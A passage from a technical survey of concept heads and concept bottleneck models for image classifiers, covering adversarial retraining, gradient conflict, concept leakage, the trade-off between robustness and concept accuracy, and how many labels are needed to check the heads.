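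They also combined joint and hybrid training with adversarial training. At each step, an attack changes the image to raise the concept loss, and the network then trains on a weighted sum of the ordinary species loss, the ordinary concept loss and an adversarial loss. In the results for the birds below, "erased" is the share of targeted concepts that an attack removed, and "introduced" is the number of false concepts it added, relative to the number originally present.

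| Training | Species error | Concept error | Erased | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 19% | 13% | 66% | 33% |
| Sequential | 24% | 7% | 56% | 30% |
| Hybrid | 21% | 11% | 59% | 31% |
| Joint, adversarial | 27% | 19% | 32% | 13% |
| Hybrid, adversarial | 28% | 18% | 23% | 23% |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that sequential training gives lower concept error than joint training but worse task performance. Koh and colleagues' bird results support only the claim about task performance. A likely reason for the disagreement is the weight of the concept loss, which Sinha and colleagues set to 0.001 on the birds and Koh and colleagues set to 0.01. The weight can't fully explain the disagreement, because Sinha and colleagues' concept error is also twice as high for sequential training, which doesn't use that weight. Still, the comparison suggests that joint training keeps the concepts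 accurate only if the developer gives the concept loss enough weight.

Joint training also made the concepts easier to attack. Sinha and colleagues expected this, because concepts learned together with the output are more likely to depend on chance correlations with it. Adversarial training at least halved the share of erased concepts, but on clean photographs it raised both species and concept error by 6 to 8 percentage points. On the X-rays, the concept error fell from 0.58 to 0.53 for the hybrid, while the grade error rose from 0.40 to 0.45.

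In the joint bird model, an attack aimed at the concept scores erased 66% of the concepts, while an ordinary attack that ignored those scores erased only 1%. Training the heads on images that fool the output therefore probably won't prepare them for an attacker who targets them, because those images are too easy for the heads. The developer needs the version of the objective with the second attack to defend against such an attacker.

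These experiments don't test the full joint objective, because the species loss in the paper's main formula uses clean images. The paper is also inconsistent about the adversarial loss, which the main text defines on the concept predictions but the pseudocode defines on the species prediction for the same attacked images. If the experiments used the pseudocode's version, the gains in concept robustness came from a loss with no concept labels in it, which would be surprising.

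### When the gradients conflict

In the worked example, the task loss pushes the head's score down and the concept loss pushes it up, so the two gradients partly cancel. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. They argue that conflict alone does no harm, since the average gradient still gives a direction that lowers the total loss. Conflict becomes harmful when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves steeply. A step then helps the task with the larger gradient less than that gradient predicts, and hurts the other task more than predicted.

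Adversarial retraining probably meets these conditions. The concept heads are accurate at the start, so the concept gradient is small, while each new attack makes the task gradient large.

The remedy Yu and colleagues propose, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If $g_1 \cdot g_2 < 0$, it replaces $g_1$ with

$$g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2,$$

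does the same for $g_2$ with the roles exchanged, and adds the results. On the worked example this works very well. The first step lowers the head's score to 0.94, because the concept loss starts at zero and has no gradient yet. After that, the projected task gradient is $(0, 0.8)$, which leaves the head's coordinate alone. With $\lambda = 1$, the task loss reaches zero after 25 steps, near $h = (1, -2.04)$, and the head's score never drops below 0.94. The weighted sum let it drop to 0.70. Projection also makes the choice of $\lambda$ much less important, since even a small concept gradient has a direction to protect.

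PCGrad doesn't help when the two losses truly conflict. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that it either reaches the minimum of the total loss or stops where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider the second outcome unlikely in practice, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. But in the one-unit trunk, any two conflicting gradients are exactly opposed, whatever the batch. Training stops after one step, at $h = 0.94$, with the head right and the output still wrong.

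With many heads, projecting pairs of gradients may leave some conflicts. *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025) projects each gradient onto the subspace orthogonal to all the others, so that the final update conflicts with none of them. With 112 concepts, this could rule out up to 112 directions for the task gradient at every step. A developer can avoid this by summing the concept losses first, but training may then sacrifice one concept for the rest.

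*Recon* (2023) counted gradient conflicts during training and found that methods that change the gradients made conflicts only slightly rarer in some cases and more frequent in others. It instead finds the shared layers with the most conflict and gives each task a separate copy. With concept heads, this would remove the conflict, but the heads would then read layers that the output no longer uses, so an overseer would learn about a second network instead of the one producing the output.

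*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reports that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matches or beats complicated multi-task optimisers. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reports a similar result for weighted sums with the right weights, and suggests that earlier comparisons may have used badly tuned baselines. According to *AutoScale* (2025), finding the right weights efficiently is still an open problem. That problem is hardest with many tasks, but with only one weight, $\lambda$, a developer can try half a dozen values and compare the species and concept errors. Recent work such as *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still uses a plain weighted sum for training.

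A fixed $\lambda$ can become unsuitable as the losses change in size. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, adjust it during training with the running means of the two losses:

$$\tilde\lambda = \lambda \, \frac{\overline{L_Y}}{\overline{L_C}}.$$

This keeps the concept term about as large as the task term. When a new attack raises the task loss, the weight on the concepts rises too, as a developer would want. However, Moreau and colleagues trained their concept layer from scratch, so its loss was large at first. In adversarial retraining, the heads already work, so $\overline{L_C}$ starts near zero and $\tilde\lambda$ can become very large. In the worked example, any weight above 10 made training diverge. Using the method here would therefore require an upper limit on $\tilde\lambda$.

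### Leakage

The main objection to joint training is that the concept predictions can encode other information while concept accuracy stays high. Suppose a bottleneck classifier has "red wing" as its only concept and has to tell cardinals from summer tanagers. Both birds have red wings, so a classifier given the concept labels scores them the same, and its hinge losses on one bird of each kind add up to at least 2.

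Joint training can get around this by giving the cardinal a concept score of 1.00 and the tanager 0.99. An output that subtracts 0.995 and multiplies by 200 then scores the birds +1 and −1, and the task loss is zero. The squared concept loss on the tanager is only 0.0001, so the total loss falls unless $\lambda$ is above 20,000. Both scores are far above the threshold, so concept accuracy is still 100%. But the concept score now encodes the species. Information that a concept prediction carries beyond the named concept, and that the output uses, is called leakage. Sequential training does not push the heads toward this, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because it finishes training the concept predictor before introducing the species loss.

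Leakage shows up when a person corrects the concepts. Overwriting 0.99 with the true value of 1 changes the prediction from tanager to cardinal. Koh and colleagues saw something similar on the X-rays. When they lowered $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

The effect is much larger on the bird photographs if each photograph keeps its own noisy labels. A joint bottleneck then identifies the species about 70% of the time and a sequential one about 40%. When human labels replace the predicted concepts, the joint model drops to about 15% and the sequential one only to about 30%. Joint models that start from the same pretrained trunk encode the extra information in similar ways, so the output layers of one work quite well on the concept predictions of another. This similarity disappears when the trunks start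 from random weights. Much of the extra information is in concepts that are nearly always absent or nearly always present, where a sequential model's predictions would carry little information.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured leakage by leaving some known attributes out of the concept set and testing how much the concept scores reduced uncertainty about them, beyond what the true concept labels did. On CIFAR-10 the reduction was 18.5% for a bottleneck and 19.8% for an ordinary network. On the bird dataset it was 3.8% for both, so the bottleneck kept out almost none of the extra information.

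To prevent this, they add a third term to the joint loss. It pulls each concept score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, so that all red-winged birds get nearly the same score. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, so that the output could no longer use a difference of 0.01. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with one trained under the strongest penalty they tried. MPI3D is a set of pictures of simple objects in controlled positions.

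| Dataset and model | Leakage | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ordinary | 3.8% | 96.3% | 77.6% |
| Birds, penalised | 2.4% | 95.8% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 18.5% | 84.8% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10, penalised | 17.6% | 84.8% | 70.5% |
| MPI3D, ordinary | 28.1% | 100% | 99.9% |
| MPI3D, penalised | 0.0% | 100% | 24.9% |

Concept accuracy is almost useless for detecting leakage. On MPI3D it is perfect both for a model that leaks heavily and for one that doesn't leak at all. Task accuracy collapses in the model that doesn't leak, which shows how much of the ordinary model's success came from leaked information, since the concepts alone don't determine the answer. Almudévar and colleagues accept this loss in exchange for concept predictions that don't leak. The penalty is less convincing on photographs, as it removed only a small part of the leakage on CIFAR-10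 and still lowered task accuracy by 3 points.

Moreau and colleagues penalise leakage more directly, by estimating how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than the true concept does. On news articles with pictures, this cut the measured leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while task accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. Correcting concepts by hand then consistently improved the model's answers, whereas it made one competing model worse. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) instead have a developer specify which concepts each class may depend on, so the score for "T-shirt" can use "top" but not a signal hidden in an unrelated concept.

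### Whether leakage matters for side heads

All of this concerns bottlenecks, where the output can get information about the crest only through the concept scores. With side heads, the trunk can encode that information in any coordinate of $h$ and the upper layers can use it there, so encoding it in the score for "red wing" has no advantage in training. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure leakage as a model's accuracy beyond what the true concepts would allow. For a related reason, they exempt models with a path around the concepts, because such models can legitimately exceed that limit.

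Leakage in the strict sense can't occur with side heads, and a penalty against it would probably reduce accuracy for little benefit. Nobody can correct the output through side heads, so the overseer only needs their predictions about the photograph to be accurate.

A head can still predict a concept correctly from the wrong features. If every cardinal in the training data has the label "red wing", a head can predict wing colour from whatever the trunk encodes about the species. Joint training may encourage this, since features that identify the species lower both losses. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a crow until the output is "cardinal". If the attack changes the species features in $h$, a head that relies on them will predict "red wing". The rule "a cardinal has red wings" holds, so the overseer sees nothing wrong. Such a head would be no use as a check on the output, even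 with perfect concept accuracy on clean photographs.

A head fitted to a frozen trunk can have the same fault, but its concept loss can't make the fault worse by changing the trunk. The best protection is to label the concepts in each photograph individually, as with the X-rays, and to include birds whose colour is unusual for their species. The developer can then measure concept accuracy on those birds and on photographs where an attack has changed the output. If the heads fail mainly when the output does, they aren't independent enough of it to be useful, even though joint training has kept them accurate.

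## Do robustness and concept accuracy need the same features?

The value of joint training depends partly on how training on concept labels affects the output's robustness. If the trunk needs the same features to withstand attacks and to predict concepts, the labels should make the output more robust too, and a developer who freezes the trunk misses that benefit. If the two tasks need different features and the trunk can't represent both, every gain in concept accuracy reduces robustness, and freezing the trunk or refitting the heads afterwards looks better. The trunk may also be able to represent both sets of features, in which case the labels would keep the heads working without helping or harming the output.

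### Features smaller than the attack

A linear classifier is enough to see when an attack makes a feature useless to the output. Suppose each photograph has two coordinates, $p$ for the shape of the beak and $q$ for fine barring on the breast. One species has $p = 1$ and $q = 0.1$, and the other has $p = -1$ and $q = -0.1$. The output is $s = v_p\,p + v_q\,q$, with weights that aren't negative. If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the lowest score for a bird of the first species is

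$$s_{\text{worst}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,v_p + (0.1-\varepsilon)\,v_q.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the barring raises this worst-case score, so adversarial training favours using it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the second term is $-0.1\,v_q$, so training pushes $v_q$ towards zero, even though the barring still identifies the species perfectly on clean photographs.

On photographs attacked with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, no head for barring that relies on $q$ can work, because the attacker can change $q$ from 0.1 to −0.1. This is true under all three strategies, so it gives no reason to prefer one of them.

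On clean photographs, the head can predict the concept as long as the trunk encodes $q$. Suppose the trunk from the earlier worked example starts with $W$ as the identity, and the output weights are fixed at $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. At first, $q$ enters $h$ along the direction $(0, 1)$. Training can move this direction only along $v$, and the output stops responding to $q$ when the direction reaches $(-0.48, 0.36)$, which is perpendicular to $v$ and 0.6 times as long. The trunk still encodes the barring, and a refitted head can recover it. But if the trunk had only one unit, the output could stop responding to $q$ only if the trunk stopped encoding it. So on clean photographs, robustness and concept accuracy conflict only if the trunk has too few units.

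### Concept detectors in a robust network

Some evidence for competition comes from Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs, once normally and once on PGD attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The normal network reached 94.29% accuracy on clean images and close to 0% under attack. The robust network reached 83.42% on clean images and 50.00% under attack.

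They then labelled individual units in the last block of layers. Their method runs a separate set of images through the network and compares each unit's responses with how strongly CLIP associates the same images with each candidate word. If the best match is close enough, the unit counts as a detector for that word. The robust network had 30 colour detectors and the normal one had 2, but the robust network had fewer detectors for objects, scenes and parts. The normal network had 15 units for dogs, 11 for cars and 10 for cats, while the robust one had 1, 3 and 3. The two networks were more alike early in training and diverged after the fifth epoch.

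Khan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training harms a network's ability to detect higher-level concepts. They suggest that these concepts often depend on fine patterns that small pixel changes can easily disrupt, whereas colour is more resilient.

These counts are weak evidence about a trained head, because a head can combine all the units in a layer. Suppose $a$ is wing colour and $b$ is the background, varying independently and by equal amounts, and two units compute $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Each has a correlation of only 0.71 with wing colour, so neither would pass a strict threshold for detectors. But a head that adds the two units and divides by $\sqrt{2}$ recovers $a$ exactly. A unit that does detect a concept well guarantees that a head can be at least as accurate, since the head can use that unit alone. A fall in the number of detectors therefore removes a guarantee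 but doesn't show that heads would fail.

The dog, car and cat detectors are also a special case because the network was trained to output those classes, so losing them in the last block is different from losing the concept of a tail or a wheel. Both networks were trained from scratch, so the experiment doesn't show what retraining would do to features that already exist. The result is, if anything, encouraging for a head that predicts wing colour.

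### Training on part labels and attacks together

Labels for the parts of an object give more direct evidence, and it points towards agreement. Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2023), in *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier in two stages. A large network assigns every pixel to a part, such as a bird's head or a car's wheel, or to the background. A tiny classifier then predicts the object from this map alone. They trained both stages together on

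$$(1-c)\,L_{\text{class}}(x^*) + c\,L_{\text{parts}}(x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is an image altered to raise the classification loss and $c$ sets the weight of the part labels. This is joint training with a bottleneck, and it computes the part loss on images that attack the output, one of the options for the joint objective.

One of their datasets has 24,095 photographs in 11 broad classes, with labelled parts. The table shows results on this dataset after adversarial training with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel. Robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks.

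| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Two-stage model, no part labels | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Two-stage model with part labels | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Two heads on a shared trunk, with part labels | 84.6 to 86.1% | 38.2 to 39.4% |

The part labels raised clean accuracy by almost 9 points but did not change robust accuracy. The small gain in robustness over the ResNet-50 came from the two-stage design. So the paper's title is true of the models as a whole, but in this comparison it is not true of the labels.

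The labels may still help a developer who wants robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues also used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable weight that trades clean accuracy for robustness. At about 91% clean accuracy, the ResNet-50 reached 7.7% accuracy under attack and the two-stage model reached 19.8%. A developer can apparently trade the extra clean accuracy for robustness. However, the comparison didn't include a two-stage model trained without the labels, so the two-stage design may account for part of the gain.

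The last row of the table is the closest to a classifier with side heads, because the output uses the features in the shared trunk and not the predicted parts. The range covers five models with $c$ between 0.1 and 0.9. If parts and robustness competed for capacity in the trunk, a larger $c$ should have lowered robustness, but the model with $c = 0.9$ was at 39.4% and the one with $c = 0.1$ at 38.9%. The two-stage models showed a vague trend toward lower robustness at larger $c$, which Sitawarin and colleagues attribute to the smaller weight on the classification loss.

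Adversarial training also made the part predictions much more robust. When PGD attacked the part predictions directly, the model still labeled 62.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 9.6% for a two-stage model without adversarial training. The comparison doesn't include clean part accuracy before and after adversarial training, so we can't tell how much clean accuracy, if any, was lost.

Robust part predictions may be less useful to an overseer than that figure suggests. When an attack on the output succeeded, the predicted parts usually kept roughly the right outlines but were labeled as parts of a different object, so a dog's head might be labeled a bird's head. The parts then agree with the wrong output, and comparing the two reveals no inconsistency.

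Gradient attacks can make part-based models look more robust than they are. Another model of this type, ROCK, has a step that gradients can't pass through, so a gradient attack may fail even if the model isn't robust. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided such steps and checked that accuracy fell to about 1% when they allowed changes of 32 brightness levels, as it should if the attack works.

### Part labels beside a standard network

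Of the published larger-scale methods, the one in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to side heads. Li, Liu and colleagues labelled parts in 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained a separate network to label the remaining training photographs. They then attached small extra layers to the last three blocks of a ResNet-50. During adversarial training, these layers predicted parts from the network's features, and the part loss was added to the classification loss. They discarded the extra layers after training, leaving a standard classifier.

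The model trained with part labels had a clean accuracy of 67.8%, compared with 67.1% for a ResNet-50 with the same training but no part labels. Under the type of attack used in training, which changes each pixel by up to 4 brightness levels, its accuracy was 39.1%, compared with 38.1%. This one-point gain is about as large as the sampling error of either figure, since the test used 10,000 images. But the model also did better on attacks it hadn't trained on. Under one that limits the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, its accuracy was 24.3%, compared with 21.6%. Its average over four attacks was 20.8%, compared with 19.3%, a difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

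The gain depended heavily on where the extra layers were attached. In the next table, "linked" means the layers at earlier blocks also receive features from later ones.

| Blocks with part labels | Clean | Changes up to 4 levels | Changes up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 38.1% | 12.6% |
| Last one | 67.3% | 36.9% | 8.8% |
| Last two, linked | 67.6% | 37.1% | 11.7% |
| Last three, not linked | 67.4% | 36.9% | 11.7% |
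| Last three, linked | 67.8% | 39.1% | 13.6% |

Li and colleagues use the last four rows to argue that each element of their design contributes. But three of the four designs are less robust than the network without part labels, and only the complete design is more robust. Concept heads attached at a single late layer most resemble the design in the second row, which lowered robustness by 1.2 points against the weaker attack and 3.8 against the stronger one. All four designs raised clean accuracy slightly, so the three incomplete ones did worse only under attack.

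Label quality and coverage also mattered. With only the hand-made part labels and none of the automatic ones, clean accuracy was 65.5% and accuracy under the weaker attack was 33.0%, both lower than for the network without part labels. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting to the hand-labelled photographs. Their main results cover only the classifier's output, because they kept the extra layers light and designed them to improve recognition rather than to predict parts well. The experiment shows that side layers can help the output a little, but it doesn't show whether an overseer could have relied on the layers' predictions.

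### When the output depends on the concepts

In a bottleneck, the output depends on the concept predictions, which could change the output's robustness even if the trunk stays the same. *Interpretable but Fragile?* isolates this effect by giving an ordinary classifier and a bottleneck the same frozen ResNet-50. It creates the test images with an image generator and alters them in two ways. Changes in latent space, the paper's term for the generator's random input, alter the image gradually. Changes in concept space switch attributes on or off before the image is generated, so the new image may show a wing of a different colour.

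When an attacker chose the changes, the bottleneck was more robust to changes in latent space and less robust to changes in concept space. Random changes gave the bottleneck no such advantage. On the bird images, switching five of 15 concepts at random changed the predicted species in 77.7% of cases for the ordinary classifier and 80.1% for the bottleneck. This was the only difference on birds that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On an easier dataset with ten classes, both classifiers rarely changed their predictions. Adding more concepts there didn't consistently help the bottleneck, which was very slightly more stable than the ordinary classifier with 27 concepts and less stable with 36.

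These results fit the idea that a bottleneck passes on only the changes that affect its concepts. They may also help explain why earlier studies disagreed, since Sinha and colleagues measured attacks on concept predictions, while another study found bottlenecks more accurate under weak and moderate attacks on the final class. But a different prediction after a concept change isn't always a mistake, because a bird with a different wing colour may look more like another species. And since the trunk was frozen, the comparison can't show which features adversarial retraining would produce. It mainly gives a reason not to assume that results from bottlenecks apply to side heads.

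### Concept guidance without an attacker

Concept labels can also make a network more reliable when the test images differ from the training images. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) used a language model to list typical concepts for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and an image model to find them in 1,500 training photographs. They then fine-tuned vision transformers so that the pixels that most influenced the output lay inside the concept regions. A second loss term kept the predictions stable.

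Concept guidance raised one transformer's accuracy on ordinary test photographs from 81.53% to 82.57%. On ImageNet-A, natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, accuracy rose from 16.09% to 26.05%. When the regions covered whole objects instead of concepts, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 24.12%. Elisha and colleagues take this as evidence that concepts are better guidance than object outlines, but the difference is small, and what appears to be the same concept-guided set-up scored 24.11% in another of their comparisons. Most of the benefit may therefore come from making the model ignore the background. The second loss term was also necessary, since without it accuracy was only 79.82% on the ordinary photographs and 17.96% on ImageNet-A.

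No attacker altered the ImageNet-A images, although they are usually described as "natural adversarial examples", so the method's benefit on them may not carry over to real attacks. In tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, adversarial training didn't improve robustness to image corruption or misleading backgrounds, so a model can gain one kind of robustness without the other. The method also trains the output to use the right regions without training any head to name what is in them.

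### What decides whether they compete

Khan and colleagues found fewer part detectors after adversarial training, while Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks that predicted parts fairly well under attack and were no less robust for it. These results are compatible if a robust classifier doesn't need part detectors but can contain them. Part detectors would then decline under adversarial training alone, but adding concept labels would preserve them with little loss of robustness. This in-between case seems the best reading of the evidence so far, at least for parts.

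The type of concept probably matters a lot. A wing's outline covers many pixels, and its colour differs from other colours by far more than 8 brightness levels, so small changes can't easily hide either. Fine barring has a much weaker signal, like $q$ in the linear example. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that part labels made ordinary networks rely somewhat more on shape. On images with the texture of something else, a ResNet-50 was 40.6% accurate and the two-stage model was 44.7% accurate. None of these studies trained heads for fine textures under attack, where I expect protection to reduce concept accuracy most.

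The size of the attack determines which concepts count as fine-grained. Li and colleagues trained against changes of 4 brightness levels, and the other two groups against 8, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them is of little use. Testing a finished model with larger changes doesn't help much either, because a model trained against larger attacks might learn different features.

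Capacity could explain part of the disagreement. Mądry and colleagues found that robustness requires a larger network, and Khan and colleagues used a ResNet-18 where the part-label studies used a ResNet-50. The smaller trunk may have lost detectors that a larger one could keep. Sitawarin and colleagues got similar benefits with two other network designs, but they chose designs of about the same size, so their result doesn't test this explanation. The depth at which attacks act may also matter, since Li and colleagues' results depended heavily on the choice of blocks.

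Concept labels apparently help even when the output doesn't have to use the concepts, since the two-headed model did about as well as the two-stage one. In a further experiment, Sitawarin and colleagues gave the small classifier the original image along with the predicted parts, and clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to between 72.7% and 82.6%. Bypassing the parts was therefore harmful when the bypass started from the raw pixels, but not when it started from the shared features. The part labels may help by shaping the trunk, which they can also do through side heads.

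### An experiment to settle it

The obvious test would compare all three strategies on one network. A developer could train a ResNet-50 on photographs with individually labelled concepts, fit heads at one or more layers, and save the network and heads. Four retraining runs would start from this saved copy, with the same attack and the same number of attacked photographs. The baseline would train the whole network on the task loss alone. The other three would respectively freeze the layers below the heads, alternate between task and concept phases, and train on both losses together.

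After each run, the developer would measure task accuracy on clean photographs and under a new attack computed against the retrained network. For every concept, they would also measure the accuracy of the old head, as saved before retraining, and of a head refitted on the final trunk. For alternation and joint training, they should also test the head that the strategy produced. They should test every head on both clean and attacked photographs, and in each case average its accuracy on photographs with the concept and its accuracy on those without it. Otherwise, a head that never predicts a rare concept can look accurate.

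The three possible relations between robustness and concepts predict different results.

| Relation | Refitted heads after the baseline run | Robust accuracy as joint training gives concepts more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same features | As accurate as before, or more so | Rises |
| Room for both | May get worse | Stays level |
| Competition | Get worse | Falls |

The weight on the concept loss should stay in the range where training is stable and the task loss still clearly influences it, since a large enough weight on any second loss will harm the output. A joint run with shuffled concept labels would be a useful control. If real labels raise robust accuracy and shuffled ones don't, the gain comes from the concepts and not just from having another loss.

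The developer could repeat joint training with one group of concepts at a time, such as large parts, colours or fine textures, to tell the explanations apart. If training on textures reduces robustness in a narrow trunk but not in a wide one, the narrow trunk lacks capacity. If a refitted texture head works on clean photographs but fails under larger attacks at every trunk width, the texture signal is probably too small to withstand the attack. The developer could also measure, before retraining, how much each head's gradient overlaps with the output's. If heads with more overlap lose more accuracy in the baseline run, the output's use of a concept affects how much its head is damaged, as the one-step formula predicts.

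The test needs several repetitions. The F1 scores of Dankworth and colleagues' VGG-16 heads varied so much after retraining that even the mean of five such runs would have a standard error of about 0.14. Starting the baseline and all three strategies from the same saved network in each repetition would remove some of this variation. Three groups of concepts, three attack sizes and three trunk widths make 27 versions of joint training, or 135 runs with five repetitions. A sensible start would be one width and one attack size, adding the others only if some group of concepts reduces robustness.

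## How many concept labels are needed, and how accurate the heads must be

Freezing, alternation and joint training all start from heads already fitted and checked on labelled photographs. After that, they need concept labels at different times.

| Strategy | Labels used during retraining | Labels used to check the heads |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing the layers below the heads | None | None for unaltered photographs, some for attacked ones |
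| Alternating updates | A labelled set in every concept phase | A held-out set in every round |
| Joint training | Some in every training step, or nearly every one | A held-out set, at least at the end |

The same labelled photographs can be reused after each round of retraining, because a label describes the photograph and stays valid when the trunk changes. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 photographs to fit the heads for 112 attributes and 700 to check them. That takes 190,400 yes-or-no judgements, however many rounds there are. Labelling new photographs for each of ten rounds would take about 1.9 million. The developer needs new labels mainly when retraining adds kinds of input that the old set doesn't cover.

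Joint training doesn't need concept labels on every photograph. Let $m_{jk}$ be 1 if somebody has labelled concept $k$ on photograph $j$ and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be the total number of labels. The concept term is then

$$\frac{\lambda}{M} \sum_{j,k} m_{jk}\, L_C\big(c_k(h(x_j)), a_{jk}\big).$$

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) trains a concept layer in this way, using only the known labels, but on a frozen network. In joint training, photographs without concept labels can still contribute to the species loss, as in *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024). But if only 1% of photographs have concept labels, about half of random batches of 64 will contain no labelled photographs. The developer should therefore draw the labelled photographs separately and put a few in every batch.

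### When an attacked input keeps its labels

Small pixel changes usually leave the labels valid, since attacked images like those in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* look identical to the originals. But a label for a fine pattern, such as barring, may become invalid if the attack hides the pattern. An attack that changes each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels can darken a pale feather by 8 and lighten its dark neighbour by 8, so it can hide any pattern with a contrast of 16 levels or less.

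Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, point out that the random crops used in ordinary training can remove a concept from the image but leave the concept's label unchanged, which makes the label wrong.

Rewritten text needs new labels. In Ziegler and colleagues' injury project, labellers judged only about two thirds of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites to be injurious. A developer who assumed that every rewrite still described an injury would have mislabelled the other third. Staged photographs, such as one of a stop sign partly covered with tape, also need new labels because they have no original to copy labels from.

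In doubtful cases, the developer can relabel a random sample of attacked inputs and compare the new labels with the old ones. If no label changes in a sample of 300, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 1%.

### Noticing a fall in accuracy

Suppose a head was 90% accurate before retraining, and the developer wants to notice if it falls to 85%. The developer measures accuracy on one random sample before retraining and on another afterwards. The two results will differ a little by chance. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the fall, each sample needs

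$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.90 \cdot 0.10 + 0.85 \cdot 0.15)}{(0.90 - 0.85)^2} \approx 680$$

labelled photographs. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The difference in accuracy is squared in the denominator, so small falls take far more labels to detect than large ones:

| Accuracy after retraining | Labelled photographs in each sample |
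|---|---|
| 88% | 3,840 |
| 85% | 680 |
| 80% | 200 |
| 70% | 60 |

Testing the same photographs before and after retraining takes fewer labels than testing two separate samples, because only photographs on which the head's answer changes affect the comparison. If 7% of the photographs go from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 280 are enough, compared with a total of 1,360 for two separate samples. Even if the mistakes before and after retraining are unrelated, one set of about 690 can replace two sets of 680.

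With 112 heads, a 5% test will flag five or six undamaged heads per round on average. Dividing the significance level by 112 prevents most of these false findings, but raises the number of photographs needed per sample from 680 to about 1,650. Wrong labels also make the test less sensitive. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, true accuracies of 90% and 85% appear as 82% and 78%, and detecting that smaller gap takes about 1,570 photographs per sample instead of 680.

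### Rare concepts

For a rare concept, the developer should measure balanced accuracy, the average of the head's accuracy on photographs with the concept and its accuracy on those without it. The damaged head in the worked example never predicted a red wing, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing, however rare red wings are.

Plain accuracy can be misleading on the bird dataset. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* reports that its models made 15 or more mistakes among the 112 concepts on about half the photographs. Fifteen mistakes means 87% accuracy, but the paper rates this as about as good as random guessing, because most concepts are absent from most birds.

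Estimating balanced accuracy takes more labels if the photographs are a random sample. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the accuracy on both groups takes about 1,900 photographs per sample if a tenth of them show the concept, and about 8,700 if one in fifty does. Using equal numbers of photographs with and without the concept brings the requirement back to 680. The developer should choose them from many species, though, or a head could pass the test by recognising a few species.

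### What wrong labels do

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, randomly flipped concept labels in the bird dataset and trained bottlenecks on the altered data. Their concept alignment score measures how closely the network's internal representations match the true concepts.

| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Concept alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
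| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 84.3% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 71.8% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 58.4% |

Species accuracy collapses because a bottleneck's output depends entirely on the predicted concepts. With side heads, the output has its own path from the trunk and would probably suffer less, so concept accuracy matters more here. The damage to concept accuracy is very uneven, which the average doesn't show. Park and colleagues classed about 23% of the concepts as susceptible, meaning they lost more accuracy than the average concept. At 40% noise, the heads for these concepts were 39.6% accurate, while those for the other concepts were 98.6% accurate.

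A larger labelled set can partly make up for random mistakes. If a share $\gamma$ of the labels is flipped, the difference between the average labels of red and black wings shrinks by a factor of $1-2\gamma$. Measuring that difference with the same precision takes roughly $1/(1-2\gamma)^2$ times as many labels, which is about 3 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

When a head is refitted on a fixed trunk, wrong concept labels can damage only that head. In joint training, they also affect the trunk, which may in turn affect the classifier's output.

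Park and colleagues propose a remedy in two parts. The first is sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains the weights $w$ to give a low loss even after the worst small change to them:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \epsilon).$$

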